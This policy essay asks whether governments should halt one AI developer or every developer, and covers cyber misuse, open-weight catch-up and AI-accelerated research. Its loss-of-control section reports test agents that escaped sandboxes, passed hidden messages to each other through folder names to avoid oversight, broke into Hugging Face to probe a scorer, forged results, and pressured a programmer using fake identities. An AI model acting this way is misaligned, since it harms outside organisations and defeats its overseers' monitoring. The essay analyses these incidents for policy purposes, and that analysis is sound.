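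The voluntary restriction in April probably achieved more than either government action. For about two months, until the release of Fable 5, it gave defenders access while keeping attackers out. The June order initially cut off both groups, and even trusted American organisations waited two weeks to regain access to Mythos 5. An order modelled on the April arrangement would name the users who keep their access from the first day.

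### How far behind are open-weight models?

The value of any of these delays depends on how soon somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model. AISI measures this lag by finding the earlier closed model that an open-weight model matches and counting the months between their releases. It compares models on 70 short tasks in skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering, graded from beginner to expert, and on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model has to attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

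GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June 2026, matched closed models from February on the short tasks. On the ranges, which are simulated networks, it only matched a model from the previous November. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It gives less weight to the range result because it has fewer ranges than short tasks, and the ranges also lack active defenders. The true lag may be slightly shorter, because the AISI researchers made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models.

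AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would match the April jump. Zhipu AI's release of GLM-5.3 in August partly resolved that question. Fasano and colleagues found that the model could build complete attacks on software without human help, as Mythos Preview could. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI and has an interest in this comparison, but CAISI's own assessment in September also put GLM-5.3 ahead of other open-weight models at hacking.

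Other estimates are similar. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry scored GLM-5.3 on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI and found it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told lawmakers that the US lead over foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, partly because of distillation.

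Distillation may be quick, but some evidence suggests that it copies a model imperfectly. The White House official Michael Kratsios has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Fable in developing its model Kimi K3. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, about six weeks after Fable first went on sale, and Fable had been offline for nearly three of those weeks. If Kratsios is right, the suspension interrupted the copying at most briefly. Yet Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models by a wide margin at developing exploits, The Decoder reported, and distillation may be part of the reason. Kimi K3 also helped with attacks, and its safeguards did nothing to prevent this.

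Meanwhile, the most capable closed models have improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder cyber range with stronger security and no planted way in. With their hacking safeguards turned off, both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the series that officials had delayed in June, never did. A halt might therefore still contain the capabilities of December's models for a few months, even if it could no longer contain those of June's.

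### What attackers were using by November

In late September there was still little sign of the wave of attacks that officials had feared. Software makers had issued patches at record rates over the summer, with no comparable rise in attacks, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. But on November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*.

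The NCSC's explanation includes two of the ways around a single-developer halt. Attackers were running software designed for testing a client's defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". AISI estimated in July that a long run on one of its cyber ranges cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, compared with $46 and $1.19 with two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro respectively. At the lowest price, an attacker can afford to try many more targets, even if most attempts fail.

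The report does not prove that the capabilities restricted in June had leaked. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new and that the tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent without giving typical attackers any new capability. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. Attackers could do much of this with models much less capable than Mythos. The rise came only a few weeks after the release of GLM-5.3, but the NCSC's account doesn't show how much of it was due to that model.

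However, more advanced misuse is within reach. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 can cheaply turn published security fixes into attacks before users receive the update. This weakens the argument that a delay gives defenders time to patch, since a patch can help attackers until people install it. In the same month, a flood of serious vulnerability disclosures led the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) to write a post titled *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* But more disclosures don't necessarily mean more danger, because defenders also find more vulnerabilities when they search harder.

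### How long one developer can contain misuse

For a few weeks at most, only one company had the hacking capabilities of April 2026. For another four or five months, only a small group of companies that could screen their customers had them, until an open-weight model came close. The lag varies with the test, so an official planning a halt might reasonably assume four months, with seven as the optimistic case.

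That is long enough to repair a safeguard, which took Anthropic less than three weeks, and to give defenders a head start on securing the most important software. It isn't long enough for every hospital, council and small business to secure its systems. Once a comparable model is free to download, keeping the first developer's model offline mostly inconveniences honest users.

A wider US halt would have helped only somewhat. Restricting Anthropic and OpenAI together might have delayed the open-weight versions, because copiers would have had fewer models to distil. But no US order would have stopped Zhipu AI or Moonshot AI from training their own models and publishing the weights. For hacking, then, it makes sense to begin with a short restriction on the developer concerned that exempts trusted defenders, and to extend it to any other developer whose model does equally well on the same tests.

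The estimates above don't show how far open-weight models lag in biology, and AISI explicitly limits its findings to hacking. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that removing an open-weight model's safeguards can expose biological capabilities as well. Just Security expects a jump in biology like that of Mythos soon.

If one developer loses containment of its model, the result is in one respect less immediately dangerous in biology than in hacking. Someone with instructions for a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, which governments can watch for even after the model has spread, whereas someone with a working exploit can use it at once, from anywhere.

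In other respects the biological case is worse. A software company can write a patch in days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer, so a lead of four to seven months gives less protection. Attacks on computers are also frequent and mostly survivable, so an agency like the NCSC can notice a rise and warn people, whereas the first clear sign of biological misuse could be an outbreak.

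These differences favour a wider and earlier halt for biology. The potential harm is larger, and a halt may be less disruptive because far fewer people need help with dangerous pathogens than with finding bugs. Developers could screen those researchers individually and keep selling the model's other abilities. If tests show that one company's model could help someone make a pandemic pathogen, restricting that developer alone is a reasonable first step. But the government should immediately test other leading models and bar the publication of weights for any that show the same capability, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

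## Whose hazard is a model that escapes its developer's control?

Loss of control happens when an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer doesn't notice or can't stop it in time. Unlike misuse, it doesn't require an outsider with access to the model. The danger grows with autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without human direction, because an autonomous model can take many harmful steps before anyone checks its work.

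Developers train their models by similar methods, so if one company's model gets out of control, other companies' models may soon do the same. People usually call loss of control a non-excludable hazard, partly because the harm reaches people who never used the model, but that is true of most catastrophes, so the similarity in training methods is a better argument.

Whether that argument holds depends on why the model got out of control. If the cause was local, such as a badly secured test environment or one flawed training run, only the developer responsible needs to halt. If current training methods make models everywhere tend to ignore the limits people set, the cause is shared and a wider halt is needed.

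### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden flag. OpenAI left off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. It ran the models in sandboxes without direct internet access, but the sandboxes were connected to Artifactory, a service that supplies software packages and could reach the internet.

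The trouble had begun during training in May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An agent, a copy of a model working on its own task, couldn't get a file it needed and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. More agents began leaving notes, and within two weeks some had used a flaw in Artifactory to get onto the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Artifactory crashed a week later. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on July 7.

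The next day, agents found a new way to exchange messages, by hiding them in folder names. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. It found that about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on dozens of the company's servers by exploiting previously unknown flaws in its software and using login credentials that its users had accidentally exposed online.

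Nobody had told the agents to carry out the attack. They had already worked out how to forge the flags, but they assumed that OpenAI's automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. It didn't, so they could have submitted the forged flags. METR concludes that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for answers to copy. Some agents refused to take part, and others joined even after noting that the attack was outside their task.

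Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 and had reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own models on July 20. For more than a week, OpenAI didn't know that its models were attacking another company. This was a loss of control, even though the agents were only trying to pass a test.

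### Was the cause peculiar to OpenAI?

Much of the evidence suggests that the faults were specific to OpenAI. The company had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it hadn't applied them to these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. In a later experiment, giving the model the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for customers cut the model's tendency to attack infrastructure by more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had also trained its models to work in teams when given a tool for doing so, and it believes this training led agents to communicate without permission.

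Other causes extended beyond OpenAI. Its models had never solved 198 of the ExploitGym tasks, some of which were probably impossible, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Willison (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that Anthropic and Google had also helped run ExploitGym on their models. OpenAI's technical report describes reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended, as present "in all current frontier LLMs". OpenAI has an interest in presenting the problem as industry-wide, but its rivals soon found problems of their own.

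Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. In 141,006 runs, it found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Someone had mistakenly left internet access open in a test environment belonging to an outside company, Irregular, so the models didn't have to break out of a sandbox. On August 5, Meta disclosed a similar breach by its model Muse Spark 1.1, which a letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) attributes to a misconfiguration by Irregular.

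A common supplier of test environments is a shared cause, but it doesn't justify halting anyone's training. A government could instead impose a shared-feature halt, which would stop every developer from testing models in that supplier's environments until someone had checked those environments. This would stop very little of the developers' work.

At first, Anthropic thought its incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". But when its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and added clues that the internet was real, the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. A regulator that had relied on the first diagnosis would have ordered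 repairs to the test environment and left the model alone.

The best comparison between developers was unplanned. In late July, AISI was testing seven models on a hacking challenge, with internet access on and the developers' hacking filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* reports that agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent created fake identities to pressure a programmer into accepting malicious code.

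| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 |

The uneven result doesn't rule out that current training gives every model the same tendency. The runs weren't independent, because some agents reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online. The other five models may also have been less capable, and their 44 clean runs are too few to show that they lack the tendency. Even if those runs had been independent, the models' true rate of misbehaviour could be as high as 7%.

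Models from the same developer also differ. In Anthropic's simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A developer can apparently reduce the tendency substantially without removing it.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests how a tendency to escape might arise. Researchers deliberately used reinforcement learning to train a model on 80 flawed environments (tasks and their scoring rules) that let it earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

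Any developer could make this mistake, and probably most do to some extent. In a review that spring, Anthropic flagged problems in more than a tenth of its own training environments. But flawed environments may not explain everything, because Anthropic couldn't find a definitive root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and biased reasoning did not become more common over the training runs it examined.

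The cause was therefore probably partly shared across developers and partly specific to each one. Models from several developers tend to cheat and to persist when they should stop, but the strength of that tendency and the chance of outside harm depend on how each developer trains and contains its models. In July, this would have justified halting OpenAI's hacking tests and the training that had produced the model responsible, and briefly stopping similar tests at other companies until they had checked their sandboxes. There wasn't yet good evidence for halting all frontier training. The case for wider action has since grown, because AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee and increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

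### What OpenAI stopped, and what continued elsewhere

OpenAI's own response went well beyond its hacking tests. Immediately after the incident, it paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It held back its largest run for longer and restarted it on August 28 under new security requirements, according to OpenAI's later account of Astra's development. The new monitoring uses a lot of computing power, roughly a fifth as much as the work it monitors.

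Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that, days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic had said its most capable models wouldn't need one if it followed its own safeguards. But at the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Both companies had stopped some of the same kind of work, but each decided for itself what to stop and when to resume.

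OpenAI had to stop again within a month of restarting its largest run. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now runs frontier training without live internet access and has a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The second pause suggests that repairing one developer's containment may not be a lasting solution, even when the developer spends heavily on it.

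During that pause, OpenAI also cancelled the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had done worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised tasks and at reporting what it had done, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026). OpenAI had released that predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, earlier in September, and two more GPT-6 models shortly before the cancellation (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

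Withholding a new model is a reasonable response when it behaves worse than the last one, because that suggests a problem with its own training. But a halt for loss of control also has to cover training, testing and internal use. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a ban on releases would not have prevented the attack.

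OpenAI's decisions also did not oblige Anthropic, Google or Meta to stop, or even to check whether their models had the same problem. Anthropic chose to check, but only because OpenAI had published what happened.

### How to find the cause

Investigators can test whether the model or its environment is at fault by running the suspect model in other sealed environments and running other developers' models in a sealed copy of the original one. If only the suspect model misbehaves, and it does so in every environment, the fault is probably in its training. If models misbehave only in the original environment, repairing that environment is most urgent. If models from several developers misbehave in several environments, the cause is probably shared.

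The tests should include impossible tasks, since these seem to bring out the behaviour, and every model should have the same safeguards switched off. The tests also need to be large, because it takes about 3,000 independent runs without an incident to be 95% confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one run in a thousand. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests, so even a rate of one in a thousand could have produced dozens of incidents.

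Simulations can still mislead. In Anthropic's replica of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. Investigators should therefore also search the records of real training and testing. Anthropic's first search missed a January incident, which the company found in August while preparing records for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

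Finding a shared cause also requires information about how a model was trained, which METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident lacked. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and focused on one week in July. The earlier incidents during training were outside their remit, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment, but admits that some of its judgement calls reflected a concern that companies might stop inviting outsiders to investigate. Its later agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for an initial eight weeks, can be extended, and allows employees to share confidential information.

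A government could require this kind of access from every developer, so that investigators wouldn't need an invitation. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by Representative Lieu's office, reports that members of Congress stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill after the summer's incidents, but the main federal proposals are still bills and drafts.

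### What to keep halted during the investigation

The suspect model and any models derived from it should stay offline, even for internal use. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model that led the attack. The developer should also suspend other training that uses the same flawed environments. It can probably keep selling older models with their normal safeguards, which seem to reduce the danger considerably, although most of the evidence for this comes from the developers themselves.

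Other developers should suspend hacking tests with reduced safeguards, and any training in which agents could reach the internet through a shared service, until they have checked their containment. This need not take long. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the day it found suspicious records, and had resumed them with new protections by the end of August. If the comparison tests show the same behaviour in another developer's model, the government should extend the halt to that model and its training. Safety research should be among the first work to resume, as it was at OpenAI, because it is likely to produce a fix for a shared cause.

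A practical condition for lifting the order is that the model rarely misbehaves in tests it hasn't trained on, and that the developer can show its containment would hold if it did misbehave. The order shouldn't last until someone finds the root cause of the misbehavior, because that may never happen. Anthropic had full access to its own models and training data and still couldn't find one for Mythos 5.

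## What does halting one developer achieve when AI speeds up AI research?

Halting one developer usually delays the hazard from AI-accelerated research only until the next developer catches up. The length of the delay depends on how far ahead the halted developer was and which of its activities the order stops.

### How the research loop works

Building a frontier model takes engineering, such as writing code and supervising training, and research, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results. A feedback loop forms when a developer gives this work to its own models:

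1. The developer trains a model and lets its own staff use it.
2. Copies of the model write code, run experiments and analyse the results, so the researchers get through more ideas each month.
3. Some of the ideas work, and the developer uses them to train a more capable model sooner than it otherwise could.
4. The staff switch to the new model, which can do more of the work, and the next round goes faster.

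If the models also came to choose the research directions, the loop could run without people, which would be full recursive self-improvement.

All four steps consist of training or internal use, so a ban on release interrupts none of them. It could even speed up the loop for a while, because the developer could shift computing power from serving customers to research.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay that its Anthropic Institute published in June 2026, reports that by May the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a small training program run faster. In May 2025 the best model sped the program up roughly threefold, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview sped it up about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours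 to reach a fourfold speedup.

The models were weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and Mythos Preview proposed a better next step in 64% of them. But when the researcher had chosen well, the models beat the human choice only about 20% of the time.

Anthropic concedes that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Research can speed up less than coding does because, under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the whole. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the research goes at most twice as fast. Kwa, who works at METR, applies similar reasoning to the eightfold figure, though some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Code review is already one such limit at Anthropic, where staff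 can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

### Has research already sped up?

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. Their central estimate was that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, measured on an index that combines many benchmarks (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

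METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

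One of the two conditions in Anthropic's own threshold for automated research is that the pace of progress has doubled and automation is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If a law had used the same wording to trigger a halt, officials would have been left arguing over a benchmark index.

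By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at Google DeepMind, though AI had automated some parts of the work while people remained involved. Decrypt reported that month that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and that Google credited Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and investment.

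On November 29, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, as reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have meant only that AI helps scientists design, train and debug new models, which would fit the October finding that AI had automated parts of the work, but fits less well with the finding of no significant overall speed-up. The effect may have grown since October, or he may have overstated the benefits of a technology his company sells. The October report is the better evidence, but it describes a model that is no longer Google's newest.

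OpenAI has published a graph of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text during the first and largest stage of its training. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover see "remarkable acceleration" in the graph over the past year or so. But the graph can't show how much of the acceleration came from AI assistance and how much from larger computers or better human ideas.

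Better measurements may not settle the question soon, because the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some researchers already expect the loop to take off within about a year. Relying largely on METR's assessment, Jurkovic (2026) suggests in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could arrive in early 2028 if nobody slows down. That forecast assumes the acceleration will continue, but the measurements show only that it has probably begun at one company.

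### How much time does halting the leader buy?

Suppose the leading developer is g months ahead of the next one, and a government stops all its work for h months. Without the halt, the leader would have reached some dangerous capability in month T. With the halt, it gets there in month T + h, and the follower gets there in month T + g. The capability arrives when the faster of the two reaches it, so the delay D is the smaller of g and h:

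D = min(g, h).

A six-month halt of a leader that is two months ahead therefore delays frontier AI development by two months. When the halted company resumes, it is four months behind the new leader.

The same reasoning applies to wider halts, except that g becomes the gap between the leader and the nearest developer still working. Suppose company A leads B by two months, C by three, and the closest foreign developer by nine.

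| Who stops for six months | Delay |
|---|---|
| A | 2 months |
| A and B | 3 months |
| A, B and C | 6 months |

Extending the order to B gains only one more month of delay, because C is close behind. Extending it to C as well gains three more. A government that halts most of the leading developers but omits one may therefore gain little delay for the added burden. Halting all three achieves the full six months but shrinks the lead over the foreign developer from nine months to three.

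Real leads appear to be short. Amodei wrote in a November essay, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A follower can also catch up suddenly. Google's new model scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' intelligence index in September, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Google's previous model outside its smaller Flash line, released more than seven months earlier, had scored 30. These scores cover only models that outsiders can test. The lead that matters for AI-accelerated research is between the models companies use in-house, and a regulator would need access to those models to measure it.

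The formula assumes the halt doesn't change the follower's speed. If the follower works at v times its earlier speed, it closes the gap in g/v months, and the delay becomes the smaller of g/v and h.

Halting one developer could speed up the developers behind it. Researchers with nothing to do may join a rival, and a cloud provider may rent the idle chips to somebody else. If this makes a follower a quarter faster, the follower would close a two-month gap in only 1.6 months. An order could limit this speedup by letting the halted company use its staff and computing power for safety research.

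Followers might instead slow down, because some of them depend on copying the leader. If a follower works at half its former speed once it has nothing new to copy, it will need four months to close the two-month lead. Anthropic evidently thinks that rivals can learn from it, since it said its redactions to METR's report removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". But copying probably matters most for developers well behind the frontier. Google and OpenAI have large research programmes of their own, so they would be less likely to slow down if Anthropic stopped.

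The research loop could also change the size of the lead. If the leader doubles its pace while its follower stays at the old one, the lead grows by an extra month every month, and a two-month lead becomes eight months after half a year. A six-month halt at that point would have its full effect, and the hazard would be firm-contained for a time. If every developer has the loop, followers speed up too, and a gap that once took two months to close may take only one. The close scores in September suggest that no company had yet pulled far ahead, although Anthropic's acceleration may be too recent to show in them.

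### Why developers don't want to stop alone

The Anthropic Institute reaches much the same conclusion in its essay, but without doing the arithmetic. It writes that one company could pause immediately, but that this "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

Anthropic expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. That would require several well-resourced companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. They would have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who judges. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead.

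This position suits Anthropic because it lets the company continue until others meet conditions that nobody can meet yet. The formula supports it only for halts longer than the company's lead. A developer two months ahead could stop for two months without falling behind.

On July 28, 2026, employees of competing companies made a similar argument in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. According to Nolan, the letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. It doesn't ask any company to slow down now. Reece (2026) quotes its more cautious statement that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks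 and strengthen oversight.

The letter's signatories said no company can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", Axios reported. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* records that Anthropic endorsed the letter as a company and linked it to its own research on self-improvement.

The letter is good evidence that people at rival companies see the same obstacle, but weaker evidence that they would accept a halt, because signing it required nothing of their employers. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but did want the option of one.

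A government order that bound all the leading developers would remove their fear that a domestic rival would overtake them. The federal proposals that would let the government limit the growth of capabilities are still bills and drafts. Antitrust law may also restrict what competitors can agree among themselves.

### What did Anthropic's delay buy?

Four months after the letter, Anthropic on its own delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company mainly wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment.

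If Anthropic was at least six weeks ahead, the formula would predict a delay of the full six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a delay of two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, the median result of the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress might accelerate. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The two figures differ mainly because Anthropic stopped only one activity. Lifland's estimate assumes that research and development continue during the delay, so researchers can still use existing models to find better training methods and apply them when the postponed run begins. On this estimate, about 95% of the six-week delay has no effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive.

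The estimate is therefore weak evidence on whether a halt should bind one developer or all of them. If every US company had delayed one pretraining run by six weeks but continued its research, the gain might also have been small. The exact figure should be treated with caution because it depends on uncertain assumptions about how research turns into capabilities. Lifland's group also favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, so it has no reason to overstate the benefit of a modest delay. But under a wide range of assumptions, a company can keep the research loop going without starting a new pretraining run.

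Rules that restrict internal use appear to do more. As an experiment, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that if this practice lasted throughout an AI takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants in legislation, the estimated delays are about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. These longer delays assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model.

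Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays exceed a single waiting period because the rule applies to each new generation of AI models, but they are still modest because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate because, even if six more generations of models separated the start of the loop from superintelligence and each wait stopped all progress, the total delay would be only 84 days.

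A government could write a similar waiting period into a halt order. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that a developer file a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model with an auditor. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. Training could continue, partly because banning it would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. The proposal would therefore slow the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, but would not stop it.

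Another method is to cap the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) prefer to combine a cap with the restriction on new models, because the cap slows research immediately and the restriction has more effect in the long run. If only the leader has to wait or accept a cap, the delay still can't exceed the time its followers need to catch up.

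### Can halting one developer set an example or buy safety work?

Amodei's case for acting alone depends partly on influencing other companies through what he calls a "Race to the Top". One company shows that a responsible practice is feasible, and competition for staff pushes others to adopt it. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become more interested in it. He thinks this works best for the leading company but can also work for others.

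There is some sign that one developer's example can influence oversight. Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and a White House accord later included a call for similar steps across the industry. But a company gives up far less by letting in evaluators than by stopping its research, so rivals may allow similar access but still not halt. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that a company racing to stay ahead in order to set an example also encourages its rivals to race.

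A mandated halt would largely lack the recruitment effect, since nobody would join a company because a government had forced it to stop. It could still push other developers to improve their safeguards by showing that the government is willing to use its powers, provided they don't simply respond by testing less.

The stronger argument for halting one developer is that the developer can use the time for safety work. Better security for its weights would help even if rivals carried on, because a thief who steals the leader's model gains its whole lead at once. Alignment research can also help other companies if the developer publishes it and they adopt it. According to a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety while also delaying its training run. Six weeks of such work might reduce risk more than two or three days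 of delay would suggest.

The safety work is most valuable if the developer finishes it before losing the lead, because the company that then has the most capable model may not have done the same work. An order that halts only the leading developer should therefore last no longer than that developer's estimated lead, stop it from using its newest models for capabilities research, and allow its safety research to continue. If the safety work needs more time, the government has to halt the followers too.

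People disagree about how much more time it needs. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk, whereas Lifland thinks many years are necessary. Halting one US company can't provide even a year or two when its nearest rival is a few months behind. Based on Amodei's figures for the US lead over China, halting every US developer would usually add no more than 6 to 12 months unless Chinese developers also slowed down.

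## How have other industries chosen between stopping one firm and stopping all?

After an accident, many regulators in other industries have stopped everyone who used the design, equipment or method they blamed. They stopped a single company when the problem lay in its own conduct or software.

| Halt | Trigger | Suspected shared cause | Whom it bound | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | A collision, then incomplete disclosure | None | One company's driverless cars | No end date |
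| Waymo, 2026 | Cars driving into freeway work zones | None | One company, on California freeways | Until Waymo shows a fix |
| Babcock & Wilcox reactors, 1979 | Partial meltdown at Three Mile Island | Reactor design | Reactors of that design | About two months after the accident, or more |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Two crashes in five months | Flight-control software | Every aircraft of the model | 20 months in the US |
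| Gene therapy, 2003 | Two leukaemia cases in a French trial | A way of inserting genes | 27 US trials | About three months, then eased |
| Deepwater drilling, 2010 | One blowout | Drilling from floating rigs | All new deepwater wells | 25 days, then three more months under a second order |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | Accidents in federal laboratories | A type of experiment | Federally funded work on three viruses | Three years |

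### Stopping one operator

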